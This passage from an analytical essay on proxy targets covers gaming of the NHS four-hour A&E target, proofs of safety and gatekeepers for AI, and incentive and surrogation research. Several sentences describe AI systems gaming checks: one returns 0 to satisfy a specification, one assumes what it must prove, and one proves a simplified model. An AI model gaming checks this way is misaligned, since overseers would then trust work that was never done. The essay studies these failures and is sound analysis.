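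A larger limitation is that the estimate can't show how much the whole policy changed emergency care after 2000, because it compares a hospital under the target with one that has the same staff, computers and funding but no deadline.

The method also cannot detect harm that falls evenly on patients whatever their length of stay. Ambulance queues could cause such harm, because they delay people before the clock starts and so leave no spike at four hours. Somebody who dies at home waiting for an ambulance isn't in the data. The 14% is therefore good evidence about patients inside the department, but the figure for everyone who needed emergency care could be lower.

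### Planned operations in England and Scotland

For planned treatment, Scotland provides a comparison group for England. The UK government handed control of health services to Scotland in 1999, and from 2000 only England enforced its waiting targets with published results and the threat of dismissal. England cut the longest permitted wait for admission in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a limit of 12 months, later reduced to nine.

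Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. They estimated that the English policy cut the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months by about 20%, and the share who had waited more than a year by nearly 60%. Health spending may have risen faster in England, and they tried to adjust for this. They note that they compared targets backed by penalties with milder targets, not with no targets.

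Their second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for side effects. It found that the average wait fell by 13 days and hospitals treated more planned patients, with no apparent loss in emergency care or quality of treatment. Hospitals did some gaming by suspending patients from the list or removing them, and time spent suspended did not count. This did not seem to hurt anyone on the health measures the researchers had.

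But national averages can hide local harm. Bevan and Hood describe eye clinics in Bristol that met a waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, according to the clinics' incident reports. A study of two countries would not detect harm to 25 patients, and neither the waiting-time target nor the star rating recorded it.

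### Why a gamed target still helped

Time in the emergency department was a proxy for good care, but it was also part of good care. A patient who leaves after 230 minutes instead of 290 gets something patients want, even if the doctor hurried only because a screen had turned red. For someone with a stroke or a serious infection, the hour saved may determine whether they survive. The target differs in this way from a check for ascending order, which an empty list passes without any sorting.

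Hospitals also had limited ways to meet the target without speeding up care. They apparently falsified few records, and wards had room for only so many patients admitted just to stop the clock. For most patients near the limit, staff had to assess or treat them sooner. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 48% of the time saved came from a shorter wait for treatment to start, 45% from a shorter period of treatment, and the rest from quicker initial assessment. The shorter treatment period probably wasn't a loss for most patients, since they received as many treatments as before and those admitted reached a specialist sooner.

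The four-hour target had a partial Goodhart effect. After the target took effect, a stay of 235 minutes was weaker evidence that a department was running well, because some patients with such stays were in ward beds they didn't need. It was still evidence that patients had moved through the department faster.

It is less certain how much the unmeasured parts of care suffered. There is a cost estimate for the extra admissions, but not even a rough count of the ambulance queues or cancelled operations. Bevan and Hood note that a trust could earn three stars while running a scandalously poor clinical service, and cite research that found no relationship between the stars and the quality of adult critical care. They point out that when a hospital reports success, outsiders can't tell whether all is well, whether other care has suffered, whether staff met the target in a way that defeated its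 purpose, or whether someone manipulated the figures.

Even so, they did not want to abolish targets, and wrote that nobody would want to go back to more than 20% of patients spending over four hours in A&E. They proposed making it harder for managers to predict how the government would assess them, and creating an independent body to investigate whether reported improvements were genuine. Unpredictable assessment would make it riskier to put on extra staff for one week. It would do less to deter practices that work all year, such as placeholder admissions, which only an auditor who looked at the patients' later care would notice.

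### Patients already past four hours

Suppose a ward bed becomes free when one patient has waited three hours and forty minutes and another has waited eleven hours. The hospital can improve its four-hour figure only by giving the bed to the first patient, because the second has already waited past the limit. When hospitals were meeting the standard, at most one patient in twenty could be passed over for this reason. In 2025–26 about a quarter of visits, roughly seven million, lasted more than four hours.

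The National Audit Office reports that the share of people who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. It cites an official analysis suggesting that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who wait two hours. They are often older and sicker already, so the wait may not account for all the difference.

An earlier study of more than five million patients in England found a similar pattern at shorter delays. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. This agrees with Gruber and colleagues' finding that time matters, but it also means that much of the danger now comes after four hours, when hospitals have no reason under the target to hurry.

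The target may not have caused the longest waits. A shortage of beds would produce long waits under any rule. Average bed occupancy has risen from 87% to 92% since 2011–12, and emergency departments now admit 4.8 million patients a year, up from 3.7 million. Recent gains have also reached harder cases. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* shows that the median wait for patients who needed admission fell from a peak of 7 hours 39 minutes in December 2022 to under four hours in March 2026, though the median is a poor measure of the longest waits. Researchers could test whether hospitals neglect patients who have passed the limit by checking whether free beds go to people just short of four hours more often than their medical condition would justify.

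The Royal College of Emergency Medicine has asked the government not to introduce policies that put more pressure on departments to improve headline figures without freeing beds. On an average day in May 2026, 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors and 669 in ward corridors. The four-hour clock does not run for patients in ward corridors, because they are not in the emergency department, but nobody has published how many were moved there to stop the clock.

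The government has defined "corridor care", using a 45-minute limit, so that hospitals can count it. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary hearing in March, records a warning that hospitals could keep the count down by leaving patients in ambulances. Inspectors reported some hospitals doing this under the four-hour target in 2003.

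## Proposals to let AI systems act only with a proof of safety

Some researchers propose letting an AI suggest any plan, design or program. People would carry it out only after a formal verifier had accepted a proof that it was safe. No such scheme has produced results yet, but the proposals can still be examined for places where a property that can be proved might replace safety as the requirement.

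*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes an ambitious version in which programs would carry proofs that they follow certain rules, and computer chips would not run programs without such proofs. Drones would need a proof before flying, and machines that make DNA "would not operate without a proof of safety".

The idea is attractive because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. A program this short could check the work of an AI that nobody trusts or understands.

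They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof would be enough against a hostile and very capable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, the axioms must allow some situation that violates it, and the AI might find that situation. The argument works for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description, because a proof could in principle go through every state. But the safety property must then be about the computer's states, which rules out properties like "nobody gets hurt".

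Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that humans write the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at both, so more now depends on the specification.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Within the world model, a verifier then either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

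If M is the world model, φ the specification and a an action, the verifier might show that P(φ is violated | a, M) ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable risk. People want a low risk of harm in the real world, but the formula uses M in place of the world and violation of φ in place of harm. Even a perfect verifier can't detect a mistake in M or φ.

Errors in the world model can add up over a plan. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The bound ε also has to hold for the plans the AI actually proposes. If the AI searches many plans for one that passes, it will tend to find those where the model is wrong.

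Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law can apply to stand-ins for "harm". Partly for this reason, they want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. But the AI still has to satisfy the specification, and it may do so completely without doing the intended task, as the model that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing did.

### From a gatekeeper to secure software

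The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple led it at first. The archived funding calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describe a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI and use it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were working on mathematical safety guarantees by April 2025. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

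In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. ARIA also dropped the next round of applications to physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

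ARIA has therefore moved from a purpose that is hard to specify to an easier one. This is not a Goodhart effect, because ARIA announced the change and does not present secure software as proof that an AI is safe. The reasons ARIA gave were mostly about the speed of AI progress, but ease of specification also mattered to its choice of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for these projects, argues that network attacks exploit behaviour that a program's designers did not intend, so a complete specification of the permitted behaviour would leave attackers nothing to exploit.

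Researchers have made some progress on AI models themselves. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting Python code from a neural network that had learned to add numbers. The Dafny verifier proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has an unusually clear specification.

### A proof that a DNA sequence is safe

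Laboratories use machines to make DNA with a chosen sequence. Most of this work is harmless or useful, but some sequences could help someone do harm. A machine that required a proof of safety would need a formal definition of "safe".

The obvious statement to prove about a DNA sequence is that it will not harm anyone. Whether this is true also depends on what people do with the DNA, who is exposed to it and how their bodies respond. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive the answer. He argues that an exact prediction would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take something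 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A machine can, however, check a sequence against a list. If the list and the rule for a match are precise, engineers could try to prove that the machine never makes anything that matches. Such a proof would be valuable because, as long as the hardware worked as modelled, neither a software bug nor a clever AI could make the machine produce a listed sequence. But it would show only that the machine's output is not on the list, not that it is harmless to people.

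Lists can be used in two ways, and refusing every request is also an option.

| Rule that the machine provably follows | Harmful requests it could accept | Harmless requests it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything on a prohibited list | Any that are not on the list | Any listed by mistake |
| Accept only what is on an approved list | Any approved by mistake | Any that nobody has approved yet |
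| Refuse everything | None | All |

A list of prohibitions is a weak specification because it allows anything its writers did not think to prohibit. As with the sorting programs, passing the check would become weaker evidence of safety if more people looked for gaps in the list, and an AI could help them look.

An early commenter on Dickson's post objects that Dickson attacks a claim nobody needs to make. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention a narrower goal, DNA machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens", and a list may be enough for that. But in a longer example in the same paper, the goal is to reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful, accept sequences with beneficial uses, and show that the risk from each one is below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro's "proof of safety" is broader still. The narrow goal is much more realistic, but there is a danger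 that people may achieve it and describe it as the broad one.

### Memory safety

The formal definition of memory safety is much closer to what people want from it. A program is memory-safe if it only reads and writes memory that is reserved for it at the time. Whenever it reads or writes k bytes starting at address a, there must be a reserved block of n bytes starting at some address b, with b ≤ a and a + k ≤ b + n.

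The definition refers only to the program and its memory. It is meant to stop bugs, and attackers who exploit them, from reading or changing memory that the program should not touch. A program that meets it has no such bugs, unless there is a fault below the verification boundary, such as the one in the Lean runtime.

Memory safety is a narrow goal, because a memory-safe program can still do nothing or email a user's passwords to a stranger.

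Another commenter on Dickson's LessWrong post says that code could carry a proof that it never writes outside its memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the commenter sees no way to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending it ordinary requests, because that would require a description of every other system the program might affect. Proving that DNA will do no harm poses the same problem, and is harder still because people did not design the systems it affects.

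Some security properties can be only partly captured by a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the specification would be met even though the wrong person had logged in.

### What the critics reject and accept

Hatfield-Dodds, who develops Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, is not against formal verification. One objection is that the three-part scheme only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

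Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down, so others can challenge them. This is a good reply if outsiders can read the model. A readable model would have helped with Robodebt, where the faulty assumption fitted on one line, but a model of an economy or a human body could be far too long for anyone to review properly.

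Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even small modern AI models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large for verification tools. This is a problem for proofs about the AI itself, but less of one for a gatekeeper, which can check each suggestion without analyzing how the AI produced it.

The last objection is to using AI only to write verified software instead of building general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of such software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. And a tool that recommends the best action becomes an agent once someone adds a loop that carries out its recommendations.

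Dickson's main complaint is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

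Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this among the problems that ARIA's programme still has to solve. Dickson still expects proofs to make cars and drones safer, and thinks they will be worth having for the AI software that may soon run power plants and water systems.

Omohundro answered in the LessWrong discussion that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, instead of having to verify whatever system they have, and that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. For example, an ideal weight on a spring has a constant total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. So x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. This is a fair answer to the claim that a proof requires a full simulation, but nobody has found a similar shortcut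 for proving that a system won't harm people.

Omohundro's other example is a bridge. Engineers have detailed rules for safe bridges, and Lean could check that an AI's design follows them. The check would replace "will not collapse" with "follows the rules". This is reasonable for ordinary designs because the rules have a long record of success. But that record comes mostly from bridges designed by people who were trying to make them stand up. An AI told to find the cheapest design that passes might produce one the rules were not meant to cover. The specification would also have to define where the rules apply, which Omohundro says engineers know.

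AI can introduce gaps of its own if it writes the formal model as well as the proof. If asked to verify a complicated program, it may write a simpler version that leaves out the complicated parts, where the bugs were, and prove that version correct. This is a reason for people to write or carefully check the main statement and its definitions, but not a reason to avoid AI-written proofs.

### Ruling out some failures

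One defence of the proposals is that an incomplete specification can still rule out a whole class of failures. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes in areas such as secure logins and remote off switches, even if their more ambitious plans fail. Memory safety supports this defence, because its specification is too weak to show that a program is safe in general but still rules out memory errors.

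The benefit of a safety proof depends on how much of the harm falls in the class it covers. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without trickery such as phishing. Perfectly verified code would leave the other 60–70%, and perhaps more if attackers switched to other methods. ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks.

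ARIA's call also states that a specification may be incomplete, so ARIA plans to have a separate team attack each verified system. In every eight-week cycle, developers get six weeks to build and verify, the attackers get one week to break the result, and everyone spends the last week learning from it. This tests for a weak specification better than another proof would, because the attackers succeed by finding what the specification left out. However, real attackers can take longer than a week.

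### Better specifications and probabilities

A second defence is that specifications can improve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI could propose new ones, criticise old ones and find cases where two candidates disagree. For DNA screening, experts could look at sequences that one list blocks and another allows. This can reveal harmless sequences that are blocked and dangerous ones that are allowed, but only where the lists differ, so it will miss a danger that every list leaves out.

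They also suggest using several specifications at once, with a probability for each. Suppose experts are unsure which of three definitions of harm is right, and assign them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If an action is harmful only under the third definition, a gatekeeper that accepts at most a 5% chance of harm will block it, but one that used only the most likely definition would allow it.

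Assigning probabilities to the definitions keeps people from relying on a single doubtful one. But if an action is harmful in a way that none of the three definitions covers, the calculated risk is zero. The experts could set aside some probability for "none of these", but the gatekeeper would then need to know which actions the missing definition forbids.

In explaining ARIA's change of plan, Dalrymple also claims that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat during training than tests are, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true, but a proof checker doesn't prevent specification hacking.

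### Refusing when in doubt

The third defence is to make the specification deliberately strict. Dalrymple and colleagues describe conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. If this works, everything that passes is safe, though some safe things fail. An approved list for DNA comes closest to this. It would refuse a lot of harmless research, but it would accept something harmful only if the reviewers had made a mistake.

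It is hard to know whether a specification is strict enough. A rule can refuse nine requests out of ten and still accept a harmful one. Proving that every accepted sequence is harmless would again require a formal definition of harm. Human reviewers can judge the entries on an approved list without such a definition, but then safety depends on their judgment, and the proof shows only that the machine follows the list.

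Refusing to act can also be unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. A gatekeeper for a power grid or a hospital would have the same problem.

Strict rules also cost money, so a laboratory that keeps getting refusals will ask for exceptions, and a company whose AI can't pass will ask for an easier specification. Some will be justified in asking, because the rule is too strict. But over time, a specification that began by refusing too much could end up accepting too much if people complain about every refusal and nobody notices the harmful requests that pass.

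Legal requirements would increase this pressure. In the same talk, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative limit on its risk. Companies would then have a strong reason to want the easiest specification a regulator would accept. Tegmark and Omohundro say that society should agree on the standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation about acceptable risks. Either would be better than letting each company write its own specification. But the people deliberating would need to see examples of what a proposed specification allows, because most of them would learn very little from the formula alone.

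## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, a check replaced a judgment that was harder to make. The cases differ in what the check left out and in what pushed people or machines toward it.

| Case | Purpose | Checked form | Left out | Pressure toward the check | How the gap came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Answer the question its author meant | A theorem statement in Lean | Missing conditions, conventions, small cases such as 0 | AI provers searching hundreds of statements | Suspiciously easy proofs, specialist readers | Corrected statements, provers run on new ones |
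| AI-written programs | A program that does the job described | A formal specification | Much of the description | Training that rewards every accepted program | People reading the answers, deliberately broken programs | Better tasks, stricter checkers |
| Verified software | Secure software that works | Theorems about chosen functions | Unproved code, properties nobody stated | Ease of proof, the value of the word "verified" | Fuzzing, outside audits, tests against other software | Bug fixes, clearer statements of coverage |
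| Aircraft software | Thorough testing | Each condition affects its decision | Effects on outputs, forgotten conditions | Cost of testing | Experiments with planted faults | A proposed rule about outputs |
| Robodebt | Benefits that match the law | Annual pay spread over 26 fortnights | Actual income in each fortnight | A backlog, then a savings target | Legal advice, recipients, tribunals | An end to averaging, refunds |
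| Emergency departments | Timely care | Departure within four hours | Ambulance queues, needless admissions, waits past the limit | Ratings, fines, fear of dismissal | A spike just before four hours, surveys, inspections | Spot checks, proposals for better audits |
| AI safety proofs | No harm to people | A proof within a model of the world | Harms missing from the model or specification | Capable AI, companies that want approval (both expected) | Argument only | Planned attacks on verified systems |

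### Three ways for a goal to change

The statement may be wrong from the start and give bad results even when everyone is honest. It may be adequate until a person or program searches for its weak points. Or people may come to treat the check as the goal and forget its purpose.

The cases differ in what would happen if nobody gained anything by passing the check. A statement that was wrong from the start would still give bad results. A statement that failed only under search would become adequate again, because most people who submit work are trying to serve the intended purpose. People who have come to treat the check as the goal would carry on as before, because they think they are already serving that purpose.

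Robodebt is the clearest case of a statement that was wrong from the start, because its formula assigned false debts to honest people with uneven pay. The misstated Erdős problems and Cryspen's specification, which contained a wrong constant, were also wrong from the start. In the Erdős case, a search then made the errors more prominent.

Training language models against a verifier gives the best evidence that a formal specification can fail when a system searches for ways to satisfy it. The Cowbell Packing specification would have worked reasonably well for programmers who were trying to solve the intended problem. The aircraft experiments show that coverage rules can fail in the same way, but they don't show that any company has exploited this. Emergency departments provide partial evidence, in the admissions that stopped the clock. In verified software, the clearest example is the AI agent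 that assumed what it was supposed to prove.

Some of the cases fit none of these descriptions. Most of the bugs in verified libraries were in code that nobody had proved correct, which may just mean the work was unfinished. The lean-zip theorem would hold even for a compressor that doesn't compress, but nobody exploited this. The safety-proof proposals have not yet run long enough to fail.

None of the seven cases clearly shows people mistaking the check for the goal, because that would require knowing what they believed. A minister who defended Robodebt, or a doctor who admitted a patient at 235 minutes, may have understood the difference. The evidence that people start to confuse the two comes from experiments.

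### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of how rewards move effort away from unrewarded work. A worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Let t₁ be the effort on the unmeasured task and t₂ the effort on the measured one. The worker's personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total effort, so an hour on either task is equally tiring.

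The worker earns αx + β, where α is the reward for each unit of measured performance x, and β is a fixed wage. Measured performance rises with t₂ but may include random error. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't dislike all work. Up to some total amount of time, the worker is willing to work for the fixed wage alone and doesn't mind how the employer divides that time.

In an invented example, a programmer writes specifications, whose quality is hard to measure, and proves theorems, which the employer can count. The programmer proves one theorem an hour and is content to work 40 hours a week. Working T hours a week has a personal cost of (T − 40)² dollars. The work is worth 100 × √(t₁t₂) dollars to the employer, where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each task, so proofs are worthless without good specifications, and vice versa.

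| Bonus per theorem | Hours on specifications | Hours on proofs | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $2,000 |
| $0.01 | 0 | 40.005 | $0 |
| $4 | 0 | 42 | $0 |

Without a bonus, the programmer agrees to split the week evenly. With any bonus, moving an hour from specifications to proofs earns the programmer money without adding work, so the programmer moves every hour. A larger bonus only lengthens the week. At $4, the programmer works until the burden of another hour would outweigh $4, which is when 2(T − 40) = 4, or T = 42.

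Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder renovating a house. A bonus for finishing on time could make the builder less attentive to detail, which may be why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

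The drop to zero depends on the two tasks being fully interchangeable to the worker. If they are only partly interchangeable and the worker does some of each, the best bonus (leaving risk aside) is v − s × w. Here v and w are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and s is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If v is $10, w is $8 and s is 0.5, the best bonus is $6. If s is 1.5, it is −$2, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

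If the tasks make each other easier, s is negative. When s is −0.5, the best bonus rises to $14, because rewarding the measured task also increases the unmeasured work. The four-hour target probably benefited from a similar effect, since the usual way to get a patient out sooner was to assess or treat them sooner.

An employer has other ways to protect the unmeasured task:

- Monitor its quality. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often check quality carefully.
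- Give the two tasks to different people. In the model, the best division puts the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the rest in another. The FrontierMath Erdős test is arranged much like this, because a mathematician settles what each problem means and the AI system only has to prove it.
- Restrict the alternatives. Philipp's rule against assuming unproved facts did this for one way of passing.
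- Let the worker own the long-term results. At the time of the paper, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who let the restaurant decline would lose part of its value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite supporting evidence from the electronics industry, where firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model but doesn't show that a bonus would have reduced the staff's other work. Direct tests came slowly, and in 2013 Hong, Hossain and colleagues introduced their field experiment in Chinese factories by saying that the theory was decades ahead of the evidence, according to the abstract in Organizations and Markets' *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (2013).

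The model explains AI training and coverage targets better than it explains how Robodebt began, because Robodebt's formula could produce false debts without anyone moving effort from one task to another.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The worker in the model knows that specifications matter but neglects them for money. The accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied a different problem, which they call surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is only a measure. For example, a manager who has to increase customer satisfaction may begin to think of the survey score as satisfaction itself.

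*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments comparing managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal with managers whose pay depended on several. Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal, was weaker with several measures. The tendency persisted after the incentive ended, and even when maximizing the measure would have cost participants money, so greed alone doesn't explain it. The paper attributes it to people answering an easy question ("what is the score?") in place of a hard one.

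In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) tested whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy showed less surrogation. Deliberating about the strategy made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. Consulting managers but leaving the decision to someone else may therefore do little to reduce surrogation.

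A separate experiment shows how hard it is to tell surrogation from self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people recruited online to act as the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They had to choose one of nine cheaper treatments. All nine kept the microorganism count within the acceptable range but could still lower water quality. Participants had read that poor water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and people in bad health.

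Half the participants received a fixed sum, and half received 20% of the plant's savings. On a nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference (6.03 versus 5.58).

Akinyele interprets the effect of the bonus as surrogation, in which people confuse the measure with the goal. But the bonus paid people directly for savings, so they may have remembered the old and the sick and still pursued savings to earn the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the same result without any such confusion.

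Surrogation may not require pay. Paul Black and colleagues later found that managers can surrogate on a measure simply because somebody shows it to them. Explaining one's decisions seems to help. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes research by Jeremiah Bentley in which people who could give reasons for their decisions did less to raise a measure at the expense of real performance. In the magazine's example, technicians whose employer counts the problems they close each shift may try to raise the count instead of fixing problems quickly and reliably.

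People are probably especially likely to mistake passing a formal checker for achieving the task's purpose, because they can see immediately whether the work passed. This is a guess, since these experiments used business measures, not proofs.

### Nguyen on value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a similar change in people's own values. One of his relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

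Value capture happens when a person with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. Examples of such numbers are grade averages, citation rates and likes on social media. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable because a clear number has an advantage over a subtle value, both in private thought and when they have to justify themselves to others.

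One of Nguyen's objections to value capture is about autonomy. People normally adjust what they value, and how they express it, as they learn from experience. In value capture, they leave this work to whoever designed the metric. In Nguyen's words, we "buy our values off the rack". The designer is often a large institution that needs numbers for its own administration, according to Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*.

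On this view, a metric can do damage even when its results are good. The four-hour target saved lives, but a doctor who came to equate good emergency care with care that ends within four hours would still have lost something. Someone who cares only about patients' health could reply that this loss matters only if it eventually makes the care worse.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 response to this debate, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in value capture but finds it unclear what. A proxy leaves things out by definition, but it may still be worth using if the full value is too hard to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to worse outcomes. The paper supports Nguyen by giving conditions under which value capture does harm, but its argument is about outcomes and doesn't depend on autonomy.

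In the model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, several features of the world matter, such as happiness and beauty, and each has a lowest possible level. The proxy includes only some of these features. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one feature means less of another.

Under these assumptions, if maximizing the proxy settles on a final state, every uncounted feature is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, reducing it slightly would free resources without lowering the proxy. Spending those resources on a counted feature would then raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

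This isn't always bad, because a feature at its minimum may hardly matter. In Neth's example, total value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The best possible total is about 6.64, with roughly 3.32 of each.

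Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition meant to guarantee harm. Neth objects that the condition guarantees harm only if the uncounted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests two replacements. Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state keeps at least one uncounted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy cannot give the best result. The stronger condition, "Actual Balance", requires that some uncounted feature is above its minimum now and that any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. Actual Balance holds when the starting state has 3 of each but fails when it has 2 of each.

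Before using a check, one could therefore ask whether a world that scored perfectly on it but had nothing else of value would be worse than the present one. For emergency departments it surely would be, since patients could leave on time without any treatment. But the target never came near that extreme, and the model doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also leaves out uncertainty and people who deliberately exploit a measure.

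The proof also assumes that the proxy can keep rising as more resources become available, as money recovered from benefit recipients or a count of verified modules can. A single pass-or-fail check offers nothing more to gain after a pass. A program that really sorts and one that returns an empty list both pass, so the purpose is harmed only if something makes the useless program more attractive, such as the work it saves. This may be why lean-zip's weak theorem did no harm, since the person who asked for lean-zip wanted a compressor.

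Neth considers several remedies. One is to keep changing the proxy so that it tracks whatever matters most at the time, but that requires measuring the things the proxy was meant to avoid measuring. Using several proxies at once helps, though all of them may miss the same feature. A more modest remedy is to stop when things start to get worse, but people must notice the decline and know that the proxy caused it. Neth adds that institutions may have reasons to continue anyway, as the Australian government did for almost three years after Robodebt's errors became public.

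### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The repairs in the seven cases differ in how much evidence there is that they work. Automated attacks on the statement have some of the best evidence, because researchers can count what the attacks catch. Mohammad and Sheikh's method caught far more drifted translations than a language model judge did. Tests with corrupted outputs exposed weaknesses in a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". DeepMind's prover regularly finds bad statements in Formal Conjectures, although nobody has published the error rate with and without it.

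These attacks work best when a mistake has consequences that are easy to find, such as a trivial proof or a wrong output. They help little when a statement is precise and difficult but about the wrong question, as with Erdős problem 75.

The strongest controlled evidence is for replacing a weak check with a stricter one, as Helff and colleagues did with their logic puzzles. In the avionics experiments, requiring an effect on the output removed most of the advantage of splitting up decisions. Both results depended on the researchers already knowing which loophole to close.

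Good evidence supports checking outcomes separately as a way to find gaps. Sending one packet to OpenSSH revealed an error that every proof had missed. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, hidden tests showed that the repairs worked less often than the verification rate suggested. Separate checks can also show that a gamed measure is still doing some good, as data on deaths within 30 days did for the four-hour target.

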